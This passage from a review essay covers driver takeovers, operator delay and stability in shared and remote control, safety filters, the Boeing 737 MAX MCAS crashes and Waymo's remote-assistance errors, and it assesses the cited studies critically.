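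The recordings come from cars running software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot was controlling the car in about a third of the clips. In the rest, the manufacturer's own system drove while openpilot only recorded.

In many of the takeovers, the driver was turning at a junction, changing lanes or stopping at a traffic light, not responding to a failure. Wang and Zhou removed these clips and the unclear ones, leaving 6,206 manually reviewed events in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle.

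Drivers began to act before the system switched off in 65.6% of the cases that involved braking or steering. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake is commonly what switches the system off, so the percentage reflects the design of the cars as well as the behaviour of the drivers. A researcher who starts timing at disengagement will therefore often start after the driver has reacted.

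Wang and Zhou then examined 2,031 events in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Across all the reviewed events in which drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

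This does not mean that taking over made those situations worse. Braking has to slow the car before the margin can recover. If b is how much harder the car brakes than the vehicle ahead, then

**rate of change of time to collision = −1 + (gap × b) ÷ (closing speed)²**

With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. It rises immediately only if b, the driver's deceleration relative to the car ahead, exceeds 3.3 m/s². If b is a steady 2 m/s², the driver avoids the collision with five metres to spare, but the time to collision first falls to about 2.2 seconds. That successful takeover would count among the 78.5%. The clips also cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

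Most of the margins were also fairly comfortable. In reviewed takeovers with a valid measurement of the car closing on a vehicle ahead, the median shortest time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds after. Margins were smaller in some of the 749 safety-critical cases reviewed separately. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40% of those 323 the time to collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. Some of these may be silent failures, but the recordings do not show which component was at fault.

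Wang and Zhou also fitted an equation for how hard drivers brake after taking over:

**braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming**

with speed in metres per second, the gap in metres, and looming and the gap taken about a third of a second earlier. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second, it gives about 2.8 m/s². On drivers whose data had not been used for fitting, the median error in the predicted gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres when the model was given the lead vehicle's actual motion, and 1.84 metres when it had to predict that too. A standard car-following model did about as well. The equation supports looming as a compact description of braking, without proving that looming is what drivers use.

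The source of the data limits what we can conclude from it. Some drivers recorded in-house in the Tampa area, and others were volunteers from the openpilot community, who may know their systems better than most owners. Some drivers contributed far more clips than others. The front camera does not show whether drivers were looking at the road. The selection of events also depends partly on judgement. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals in 79.4% of cases.

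The most important limit of ADAS-TO for safety is that every clip contains a disengagement, so it excludes cases where a driver should have intervened but left the system on. It can therefore be used to study how drivers take over, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely they are to fail to take over when they should.

### A driver model with human limits

Sun and colleagues designed a model to predict, during the first seconds after a takeover, whether the driver is about to crash. It is based on bounded rationality, the idea that people pursue sensible goals with limited information, time and attention.

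The researchers started with a partially observable Markov decision process in which a simulated driver gains reward for making progress, keeping to the lane and holding a suitable speed, and loses reward for crashing or leaving the road. They first trained a driver without human limits using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and then trained it further with three such limits added.

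**Perceptual noise.** The simulated driver sees the distance to other vehicles with a random error, whose standard deviation is

**σ(r) = the smaller of √(σ₀² + (k_σ r)²) and σ_max**

where r is the true distance, σ₀ is the error at close range and σ_max is its upper limit. The constant k_σ is set so that the error reaches that limit at 150 metres. With σ₀ = 0.5 metres and σ_max = 5 metres, the error is about 1.1 metres at a distance of 30 metres and 3.4 metres at 100. The model smooths successive glimpses into one estimate, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

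**Looming aversion.** People tend to treat a rapidly expanding object as an urgent threat. Whenever the gap is closing, the simulated driver therefore loses an amount of reward equal to

**c × tanh(estimated looming)**

where c is the strength of the aversion. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small values and levels off at 1. A high c makes the simulated driver more reluctant to approach the obstacle ahead.

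**Action delay.** The car carries out each steering or pedal command d steps after the driver decides on it. A step is a tenth of a second, and the delay can last up to two seconds.

These four numbers, σ₀, σ_max, c and d, differ between people and can change within a few seconds as a driver puts down a book and takes in the traffic. The model estimates them continuously with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and favours those that best explain recent observations:

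1. Start with 20 guesses, each a set of values for the four numbers.
2. Change each guess slightly at random, since the driver's state may have changed.
3. For each guess, simulate the last half second of driving and compare the result with what the car actually did.
4. Give more weight to the guesses that match better. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, copy the good ones and drop the poor ones.
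5. Take the weighted average, simulate the next three seconds with it and issue a warning if the simulated car crashes.

Sun and colleagues put 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a real car cockpit surrounded by a projected motorway. The car drove itself at 100 km/h towards roadworks in its lane. Before each request to take over, participants watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. They then had 4 to 10 seconds to take control. Each participant did this 32 times, giving 1,312 takeovers in total.

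Roughly 350 of these, more than a quarter, ended in a collision. The researchers tested the model on 200 randomly chosen collisions and compared it with two simpler predictors. One assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction, and the other used the simulated driver without human limits.

| Collisions predicted at least | Adaptive model | Constant speed and direction | Driver without limits |
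|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s ahead | 89.5% | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| 1 s ahead | 80.5% | 19.5% | 12.0% |
| 2 s ahead | 58.5% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

Two seconds is enough for a car to start braking or hold back a lane change, so these lead times are useful. But the test included only takeovers that ended in a collision, so a program that warned constantly would score close to 100% in every row. Without results for the roughly 960 safe takeovers, we can't tell how often the model would interrupt a driver who was coping. Crashes are much rarer on the road than in this simulator, so even if the model seldom warned in safe takeovers, most of its warnings could be false, as with the hazard alarm in the previous section.

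The comparison also does not show why the model did better. Sun and colleagues did not test a driver with fixed human limits, so the gain could come from including the limits, from updating them continuously, or from both.

They checked whether the estimates correspond to anything in the driver. On average, more than 75% of the periods with unusually high estimated perceptual noise overlapped with unusual eye movements, as did about 66% of the periods with high looming aversion. However, even a brief overlap counted as a match. For perceptual noise, eye movements could count as unusual when a measure of how widely or unpredictably the gaze moved was in the lowest 10% or highest 25% of its range for that session. With so many unusual moments, a good deal of overlap would occur by chance, and the paper doesn't report how much. The eye movements are therefore weak evidence that the model has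 identified real changes in perception.

### Predicting takeovers without a theory of the driver

Statistical predictors use examples to learn which measurements go with which outcomes. They do not need an account of how a driver perceives or decides, unlike Sun and colleagues' model or the cognitive architectures discussed in a later section.

Ayoub and colleagues trained a model to predict takeover time, using 519 conditions from a meta-analysis of 129 studies. They used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. With seven variables, the model had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.81 seconds, compared with 0.89 seconds for linear regression. Urgency was the strongest predictor. High urgency lowered the predicted time by almost one second, and low urgency raised it by almost 1.5 seconds.

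The method also learned some odd patterns. Greater urgency appeared to make drivers slower in the most realistic simulators. The researchers found this unreasonable and suspected that other differences between the studies caused it. More importantly, the model predicts a group's average takeover time. Ayoub and colleagues warn that collisions depend on individual times, so the model's error of 0.81 seconds gives little information about the slowest drivers.

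DeepTake uses neural networks to predict individual takeovers from data collected in the ten seconds before a request, including the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating, what else the driver was doing, and the motion of the car. Pakdamanian and colleagues report 96% accuracy in predicting whether the driver would respond, 93% in predicting which of three ranges the takeover time would fall in (under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1, or longer), and 83% in predicting the quality of the manoeuvre.

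These results come from 17 people aged 18 to 30, using a 30-inch monitor and a gaming steering wheel. Each experienced 45 events in about an hour, including false alarms and hazards with no takeover request, so they had far more recent practice than most owners would. The three ranges are also too broad to give designers what they most need, because a driver who takes seven seconds falls into the same class as one who takes 25.

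DeepTake and Sun and colleagues' bounded-rationality model would be useful at different times. DeepTake's prediction, made before the takeover request, could prompt the car to make the request earlier or tell the driver to put down the phone. The bounded-rationality model needs to observe the driver's first actions, so it can only help correct a takeover that has already begun. Its four numbers could guide the choice of help, such as a simpler display when perception seems poor or brief automatic braking when the delay is long, but the researchers have not yet tested such help on drivers. They also did not compare their model with DeepTake, and we can't tell which is better from the reported percentages because they measure different things.

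Wang and Zhou made a more direct comparison with the ADAS-TO data. They used a simple statistical model to predict whether the assistance would switch off in the next quarter of a second, and added one variable to it, which was how much the current looming exceeded what their braking equation would have produced. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of a disengagement by about 20%. But adding the variable only improved the model's ability to rank risky moments above safe ones from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model then performed indistinguishably from boosted trees that were given the vehicles' recent motion and no theory of braking.

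When set to give false alarms in about 5% of comparison episodes, the looming model caught 48% of the disengagements, but only 29% at least one second ahead. It predicted when drivers would take over rather than when they should.

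## Sharing control continuously with a machine

Pilots, remote drivers and drivers who have taken over a car all act as feedback controllers, continually correcting errors. This process can fail even when the person knows exactly what to do, because late corrections can make an error grow. In shared control, it can also fail because the person and the machine have different goals, and designers have to decide whose command reaches the wheels.

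### The crossover model

The standard mathematical account of a person steering comes from McRuer and Krendel's *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974). In its examples, an operator watched an error signal on a screen and moved a stick to keep it at zero while a random-looking input disturbed it. The researchers then changed what the stick controlled.

| What the stick set | What the operator's response followed | Delay |
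|---|---|---|
| Position | The error added up over time | 0.18 s |
| Speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| Acceleration | Mainly how fast the error was changing | 0.43 s |

The first row comes from a relatively untrained person and the other two from a professional instructor pilot. In each case the operator made up for what the machine lacked, so that operator and machine together behaved in nearly the same way:

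**operator × vehicle = ω_c × e^(−τs) ÷ s**

In this notation, e^(−τs) is a pure delay of τ seconds, and dividing by s means adding up over time. The pair corrects at a rate of ω_c times the error τ seconds ago, so the crossover frequency ω_c, in radians per second, measures how quickly the pair corrects. It closely follows changes much slower than ω_c and hardly responds to much faster ones.

The equation describes the operator and vehicle together rather than the operator alone. Operators change their behavior when the vehicle changes, so engineers cannot measure a driver in one machine and apply the result to another. Adapting can also lengthen the operator's delay, which tripled when the stick set acceleration and the operator had to anticipate. In *Virtual pilot*, a review of pilot models, Roncolini and Quaranta (2023) add that people can supply only limited compensation of this kind,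 and that tests have shown the crossover model to be reliable only when the pilot directly controls the aircraft's attitude on one axis.

Part of the operator's response also doesn't fit any such equation. McRuer and Krendel call this part the remnant and treat it as noise. Their measurements came from motivated, well-trained men giving the task their full attention, so the results show roughly the best that people can do. A driver who has just looked up from a phone will probably have a longer delay, and also needs time to adapt to the car.

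### Delay and instability

A correction helps only if it arrives while the error still points the same way. Suppose a car is swinging from side to side. If each correction comes half a swing late, it pushes the car further out. The phase margin is how far the loop is from that point, measured in degrees of a full swing:

**phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω_c × τ**

An operator who corrects at 4 radians per second with a delay of 0.25 seconds has a phase margin of about 33°, which is fairly typical. When the stick set speed, McRuer and Krendel fitted values of about 4.75 radians per second and 0.18 seconds, which give a margin of 41°. When it set acceleration, the values were about 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds, which give 29°.

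If a radio link to the vehicle adds 0.3 seconds of delay, the total rises to 0.55 seconds, the margin falls to −36°, and each swing is larger than the last. To stop this, the operator must correct more gently, keeping ω_c below about 2.9 radians per second. Just below that limit, the swings still take a long time to die out. Restoring the 33° margin requires lowering ω_c to 1.8 radians per second.

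Gentler correction leaves larger errors. For slow disturbances, the typical (root-mean-square) error as a share of the disturbance is about ω_i ÷ (1.73 × ω_c), where ω_i is the highest frequency in the disturbance. With ω_i at 0.5 radians per second, lowering ω_c from 4 to 1.8 radians per second raises the error from 7% to 16%. A remote driver with a slow link therefore has to either correct gently and drift further off course or correct strongly and weave from side to side.

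In aircraft, the unstable version of this loop is called pilot-induced oscillation. The pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging, and letting go of the stick may be enough to stop it. Extra delay in the flight controls can cause it, as can a task that requires tight control, such as landing. A pilot who responds to the swings by correcting harder raises ω_c and makes them worse. Despite the name, the pilot is not necessarily at fault, since the same pilot may fly another aircraft smoothly. The simple model also omits some causes. According to McRuer and Krendel, engineers often need a detailed model of the pilot's arm and the stick to work out how weights and slack in the control system contribute. Roncolini and Quaranta distinguish pilot-assisted oscillations, in which a vibrating aircraft shakes the pilot's arm, which involuntarily moves the stick.

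A driver has one more remedy, which is to slow the car. At a given steering angle, a car's heading changes in proportion to its speed v divided by its wheelbase l, the distance between the axles. If the driver turns the wheels by k degrees for each degree of heading error, ω_c equals k × v ÷ l, and the loop is stable only while

**k × (τ × v ÷ l) < 1.57**

With k = 1 and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, the limit is about 61 km/h for a delay of 0.25 seconds and 28 km/h for 0.55 seconds. Drivers go faster than this by using a smaller k.

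*Fundamental Rules of Teleoperated Driving with Network Latency on Curvy Roads* (Ji, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) derives the scaled delay in brackets for a more complete steering rule that also corrects the car's position. Because delay and speed enter only as a product, halving the speed offsets a doubling of the delay. Bends reduce the margin. With a delay of half a second at 5.5 metres per second, the simulated car weaved before settling on a straight path, but never settled on a circle with a radius of 5 metres. At half that speed, it settled on both.

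### Remote-driving experiments

Ji and colleagues used an automatic controller in place of a person. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) did the same, using a lane-keeping program in 180 simulated runs. The program stayed in lane reliably until the video delay passed a threshold somewhere between 150 and 225 milliseconds, after which its completion rate collapsed. Human drivers may not have such a sharp limit. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) points out that a simple controller cannot capture a person's ability to predict and adapt.

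When people drive remotely, short delays do little measurable harm. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 students drive through a simulated town with a delay of 50 or 150 milliseconds. The longer delay did not significantly change completion times, workload or the strength of braking and steering. Three drives ended in a crash at 150 milliseconds and none at 50. That difference was not significant either, but with only 29 drivers the experiment could easily have missed a serious increase in risk. An earlier motorway study by Musicant and others also found stable performance at 150 milliseconds, but a significant decline at 250.

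The effect of a delay of about 300 milliseconds depends on the task. In a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and others, drivers coped with a 300-millisecond delay in simple or slow manoeuvres but did clearly worse when steering around pylons. We would expect this from the scaled delay, since a tight course requires quick corrections.

*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) measured the whole delay, from turning the wheel to seeing the result on the screen. The simulator itself had a delay of 413 milliseconds, so adding what other papers might call a 300-millisecond delay gave a total of about 700. Studies that report only the added delay may not be comparable with one another, and a company that checks only its network could underestimate the delay its drivers face (the next section gives delays that companies report).

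The 25 participants drove at only about 23 km/h. With 300 milliseconds of added delay instead of 100, they reversed the steering wheel more often, as expected in a control loop with less phase margin. Their crash rate was 2.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.6), so the true effect could be anything from a modest fall to a roughly sevenfold rate. When the video was good, their speed with the longer delay stayed within 2 km/h of that in the best condition, but this is weak evidence about safety.

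Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also suggest monitoring drivers' hearts to detect overload early, because heart rate rose with delay. But their results table shows the interval between heartbeats rising too, when a faster heart rate should shorten it. At least one of those results must be wrong or need another explanation.

How much a delay varies matters as well as how long it is. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones, presumably because a driver can learn to anticipate a constant lag. In *Operating in the Unknown*, remote operators who had not been told of a delay adapted to it as much as those who had, and attributed its effects to their own alertness or the state of the controls. Those who noticed the delay without being told seemed more frustrated.

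A predictive display is meant to compensate for delay by drawing the vehicle where it should be by now. In a simulation by Brudnak that Musicant and colleagues summarise, a delay of 500 milliseconds raised deviation from the path by 148%. The display cut that deviation by 35%, leaving it about 60% higher than with no delay. At 150 milliseconds, Musicant and colleagues found no benefit, and drivers with the display braked harder in two of the driving challenges. The display also predicts only the driver's own vehicle, so with a delay of 500 milliseconds, a pedestrian who stepped into the road less than half a second ago still appears to be on the kerb.

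Tests on real networks suggest lower safe speeds. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the car took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out steering commands, largely because of its own steering system, so a faster network would have removed only part of the delay. The paper judged teleoperated driving to be safe below 20 km/h, based on the measured delays.

### Working out what the person wants

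In shared control, the machine's software needs some rule for how far to follow the person. Many designs use a noisily rational model, which treats people as usually choosing good actions but sometimes making mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than trivial ones:

**probability of an action = e^(β × value of that action) ÷ sum of e^(β × value) over all available actions**

The value of an action is how well it serves the person's goal. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high β they almost always pick it.

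Take a delivery robot at a junction, where according to its map going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. An operator with β = 3 would go left 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only 62% of the time. The software doesn't know β, so it starts with a belief and updates it from behaviour:

**new belief in a value of β ∝ old belief × probability of the observed action at that β**

If the machine starts by giving β values of 0.5 and 3 equal probability and the operator wrongly turns right, the probability that β is 0.5 rises to 89%. It then takes about five correct choices to bring that probability back to 50%. The same calculation can infer a goal, since each movement of a joystick towards a cup raises the probability that the person wants the cup and not the plate.

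The software can then blend the two commands:

**final command = (1 − γ) × person's command + γ × machine's command**

When γ = 0, the person has full manual control. Designers can raise γ as the goal becomes clearer or the person seems less reliable. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a cursor-steering experiment in which participants set γ themselves in one condition.

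The weakness of this method is that the software calculates the values from its own model of the world. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the left-hand path and the robot's sensors have missed it. The operator sees the tree on camera and steers right. The estimate of β drops, which only indicates that the operator and the software disagree, but the software gives the operator less influence even though the operator is right.

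Designers can reduce this problem by including the possibility that the map is wrong, so that repeated resistance from the operator counts as evidence against the map. For example, they might give a wrong map a 10% probability at the start and split the rest equally between the two values of β. They might also assume that if the path is blocked, the operator has β = 3 and the values of the operator's actions are reversed. The probability of a wrong map then rises to 33% when the operator first steers right and to 58% when they steer right again.

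People also find it tiring to share control with a machine. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), participants controlled robot arms with both hands in two tasks. One group had no assistance, another had fixed assistance, and a third had assistance that adapted to the person's state. Average mental workload in the first task was 4.3 without assistance, 5.9 with fixed assistance and 6.2 with adaptive assistance. In the second task, the figures were 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0. The study attributes part of the burden to shifts in control that people don't know about, which can make them tense their muscles against the machine until they adapt.

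The adaptive group reported a better sense of control than the fixed-assistance group but was slightly less satisfied, which the researchers attributed to mild unpredictability early on. These are plain averages for separate groups, so some of the differences may come from who was in each group. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) proposes that the robot should use its movements to show the person what it is about to do, because knowing this matters more when the assistance is unstable.

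### Safety filters

A safety filter avoids guessing what the person wants. This is software that changes a command only when the command would lead to an unsafe state, and then by as little as possible. Engineers define a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. At every moment the filter chooses

**the command closest to the person's, such that rate of change of h ≥ −α × h**

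The constant α sets how quickly the safety margin h may shrink. The permitted rate falls as h does, and h never becomes negative.

Consider a robot 10 metres from a wall that must stay at least 2 metres away. Here h is the distance minus 2, so it equals 8. If α is 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 4 metres per second, which makes 4 m/s the highest permitted speed towards the wall. A command of 3 m/s passes through unchanged, and the filter reduces a command of 6 m/s to 4. The limit tightens as the robot gets closer:

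| Distance to wall | h | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m | 4 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the robot can change speed as the filter requires. To follow the limit from 10 metres, the robot must initially brake at 2 m/s². If it can brake at only 1 m/s², it will exceed the limit, and engineers need a barrier function that accounts for speed and braking power.

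*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with a last-resort filter, which does nothing until the last moment when safety is still possible and then takes over completely. If the robot could brake at 4 m/s², such a filter would let the person drive it towards the wall at 8 m/s until it was 10 metres away, and then brake as hard as possible. This gives the person more freedom before the filter acts, but the sudden override can surprise people and weaken their sense of control.

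The researchers built a smooth filter for a realistic car-racing simulator. They had no equations for the car, so they trained a neural network to estimate from experience how safe each action was in each situation. In a study of 83 people, they compared the smooth filter with a last-resort filter and with unassisted driving. The smooth filter improved safety and satisfaction over unassisted driving without reducing drivers' sense of agency or comfort. Compared with the last-resort filter, it gave drivers more agency and comfort and was at least as robust.

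This is encouraging evidence that a filter need not feel like a struggle for the wheel. Racing is a favourable case, though, because leaving the track is an obvious mistake that drivers want to avoid. They may resent a filter more when they disagree with it about what is dangerous. The neural network also only approximates the true level of safety, so the mathematical guarantee is only as good as that approximation. (A later section covers intervention rules that software derives from a joint model of operator and machine.)

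A filter needs accurate sensing, though it doesn't need a model of the operator. If the robot's sensor reads 20 metres when the wall is 10 metres away, the filter permits 9 m/s instead of 4 m/s. If the sensor wrongly reads 2 metres in an open yard, the filter blocks forward motion whatever the operator does.

### Override and the Boeing 737 MAX

There is a good case for letting machines override people. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. That braking would probably have saved her, and the car's operator would have had no reason to object to it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the strongest argument for limiting a machine's power to override people.

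The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one. On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times with the switches on their control columns, but MCAS started again five seconds after each correction. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

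The pilots could have cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches between their seats. A different crew had done so the day before, with the same fault on the same aircraft, and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the bad sensor set off several other warnings at once. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the switches. They then could not turn the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying, and switched the power back on. MCAS lowered the nose again, and 157 people died.

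Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and counter it within seconds. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the alarms that a failed sensor would produce. In the terms of the opening section, Boeing had estimated the human error probability under the wrong conditions. Three crews encountered the fault, and two of them crashed. Three cases are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably, but they make a very low rate implausible.

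Mistaken activations can far outnumber justified ones, as with the hazard alarm in the section on monitoring. Suppose pilots let the nose rise dangerously on one flight in ten million, and a single sensor falsely reports this on one flight in a million. Ten out of every eleven activations would be mistaken. Requiring two sensors to agree would remove most of the false activations, provided the same cause doesn't make both fail.

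The machine could also treat the person's resistance as evidence that it is wrong. Twenty corrections in a row would have led the robot at the junction to infer that its map was wrong, but MCAS did not use corrections this way. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from automatically lowering the nose, but Boeing disabled that protection whenever MCAS was active. In haptic shared control, where person and machine push on the same wheel or stick, the person can usually override the machine by pushing harder.

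Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-nose event. It can still move the stabiliser without the pilots' consent, but no longer so far that they cannot compensate with the column.

### Pilots helping autopilots

Many autopilots have the opposite fault and switch themselves off when they can no longer cope, which can hand the pilot a failing aircraft at the worst moment. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested two alternatives in desktop simulations. Both use what they call capacity for manoeuvre, which is how far the control surfaces are from their limits:

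**remaining capacity = 1 − (control in use ÷ maximum control)**

In the first scheme, the pilot takes over when this capacity starts changing abnormally fast, at a rate more than about three standard deviations from its usual one. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tracked a moving target on a screen after a simulated fault had made the aircraft slower to respond and added a delay of 0.2 seconds. In terms of the crossover model, they had to anticipate more and had less phase margin. A sound signalled when to take over.

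| When the sound came | Tracking error | Rise in error after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Never (autopilot alone) | 478 | Not given |
| 5.5 s after the fault | 383 | 216 |
| At once | 354 | 82 |
| 1.1 s after, when capacity changed abnormally | 348 | 26 |

People did better than the autopilot, whose settings were fixed, and waiting too long hurt performance. The capacity-based alert gave the smoothest transfer of control, but its overall tracking error was not significantly lower than with an immediate alert. With a milder fault and only three participants, error rose by almost the same amount for all three alert times.

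The experiment tested when to alert a pilot, not whether pilots can sense the loss of capacity themselves. The researchers worked out the moment beforehand and played a sound, and participants, who knew a fault was coming, responded about one second later. The studies of real and simulated driving in the previous section suggest that many people would be slower when taken by surprise.

In the second scheme, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot advises it. Ten people who had taken part in the first experiment supervised a simulated F-16 fighter whose control surfaces lost most of their effect in two stages. They used a lever to set a number from 1 to 20 for how strongly the autopilot should avoid the limits of its controls. A high setting preserves capacity for the next emergency, but the aircraft follows the planned path less exactly.

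The combination of person and autopilot tracked altitude and speed far better than three autopilots working alone, and kept more capacity in reserve. The person's judgement may not have made the difference, however. One of the three autopilots fixed the same kind of setting at 50, well outside the range of 1 to 20 available to participants. A fixed setting within that range might have done as well. Participants had also learned good settings for each severity of fault in training, and a coloured line on the screen showed them the severity.

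Performance improved further when the autopilot received an estimate of how much control remained. Eraslan and colleagues call this the contribution of a "situation aware pilot", but the computer supplied the estimate automatically, with a built-in error. They call the work a first step and recommend larger studies with experienced pilots and realistic simulators. Such studies would also need to include false readings, like those the 737 MAX crews received. In both experiments the fault was in how the aircraft responded, and the information that triggered the alert or appeared on the screen was correct.

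## Supervising a fleet from a distance

A remote assistant does much the same job as the people who advised the simulated F-16's autopilot, because the vehicle keeps driving itself. But the assistant serves a whole fleet and looks at each vehicle only briefly, usually after the vehicle sends a request for help. Safety then depends on how often assistants give wrong answers and whether one is free to respond.

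### How a driverless vehicle asks for help

Remote staff may answer late or not at all, so a driverless vehicle needs a safe way to wait. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). This is one of the letters that several self-driving companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked how they use remote staff.

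The robotaxi company Waymo has described its procedure in detail. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's letter to Markey, a request goes through these steps:

1. The car's software meets something ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of cones that could close either of two lanes, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
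2. The request goes to a free agent with the right training for it.
3. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers a question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
5. The software decides whether to follow the advice, and the agent returns to the pool.

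The car remains in control throughout and keeps computing its own solution. Waymo told Markey that in the vast majority of cases the car finds one before the agent replies. When an agent does reply, the reply takes seconds on average.

Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously. They avoid the vigilance problem of a driver supervising a Level 2 car, but they cannot catch a silent failure, in which the software makes a mistake with high confidence and so sends no request.

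Other companies divide the work differently. Motional's car stops and sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. Approving a plan is quick, but starting from the machine's suggestion invites automation bias. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey.

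Agents also deal with emergencies. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. But when a Waymo was in the way at a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get in and drive it away (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026).

### The Austin school bus

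At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from video, an empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, and three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

The Waymo sent its remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle drove past before the agent replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

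The car had behaved correctly until it received the answer. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned had assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report based on their replies, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

The assurance is more credible for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can reject a proposed path if it detects a cyclist about to enter that path, as one does in a video published by Waymo. But if the car requested help because it could not reliably interpret its sensor data, it cannot check the answer in the same way.

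It can still weigh the answer against its own evidence. If p is the probability that the signals are on, as the car judges it before asking, and h is the probability that an agent answers wrongly, then

**probability that the signals are on after a "No" = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − h))**

Suppose agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", a car that started with a 50% probability that the school bus was active should lower it to 2%, and one that started at 90% should lower it to about 16%. Even 2% may be too high when children are boarding and the car could wait for the stop arms to fold in. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait unless the probability is below about 0.1%. A "No" from a second agent would reduce the 2% to 0.04% if the two made mistakes independently, but both would be looking at the same video and could make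 the same mistake.

The prompt may also have contributed to the error. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could answer either. Markey's report raises the possibility that a slow connection showed the agent an outdated picture, or that the agent lacked a US driving licence. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause, because the car had already stopped for the bus and several vehicles had passed it before the reply came. The agent worked in Michigan, whereas the report's complaint about foreign licences concerns Waymo's overseas staff.

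The NTSB's findings are still preliminary. The agency has since added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* quotes an NTSB spokesperson who expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

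The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is also investigating. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 over a software defect that could make them pass stopped school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so it is unclear how many involved a wrong answer from an agent.

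### Fan-out and queues

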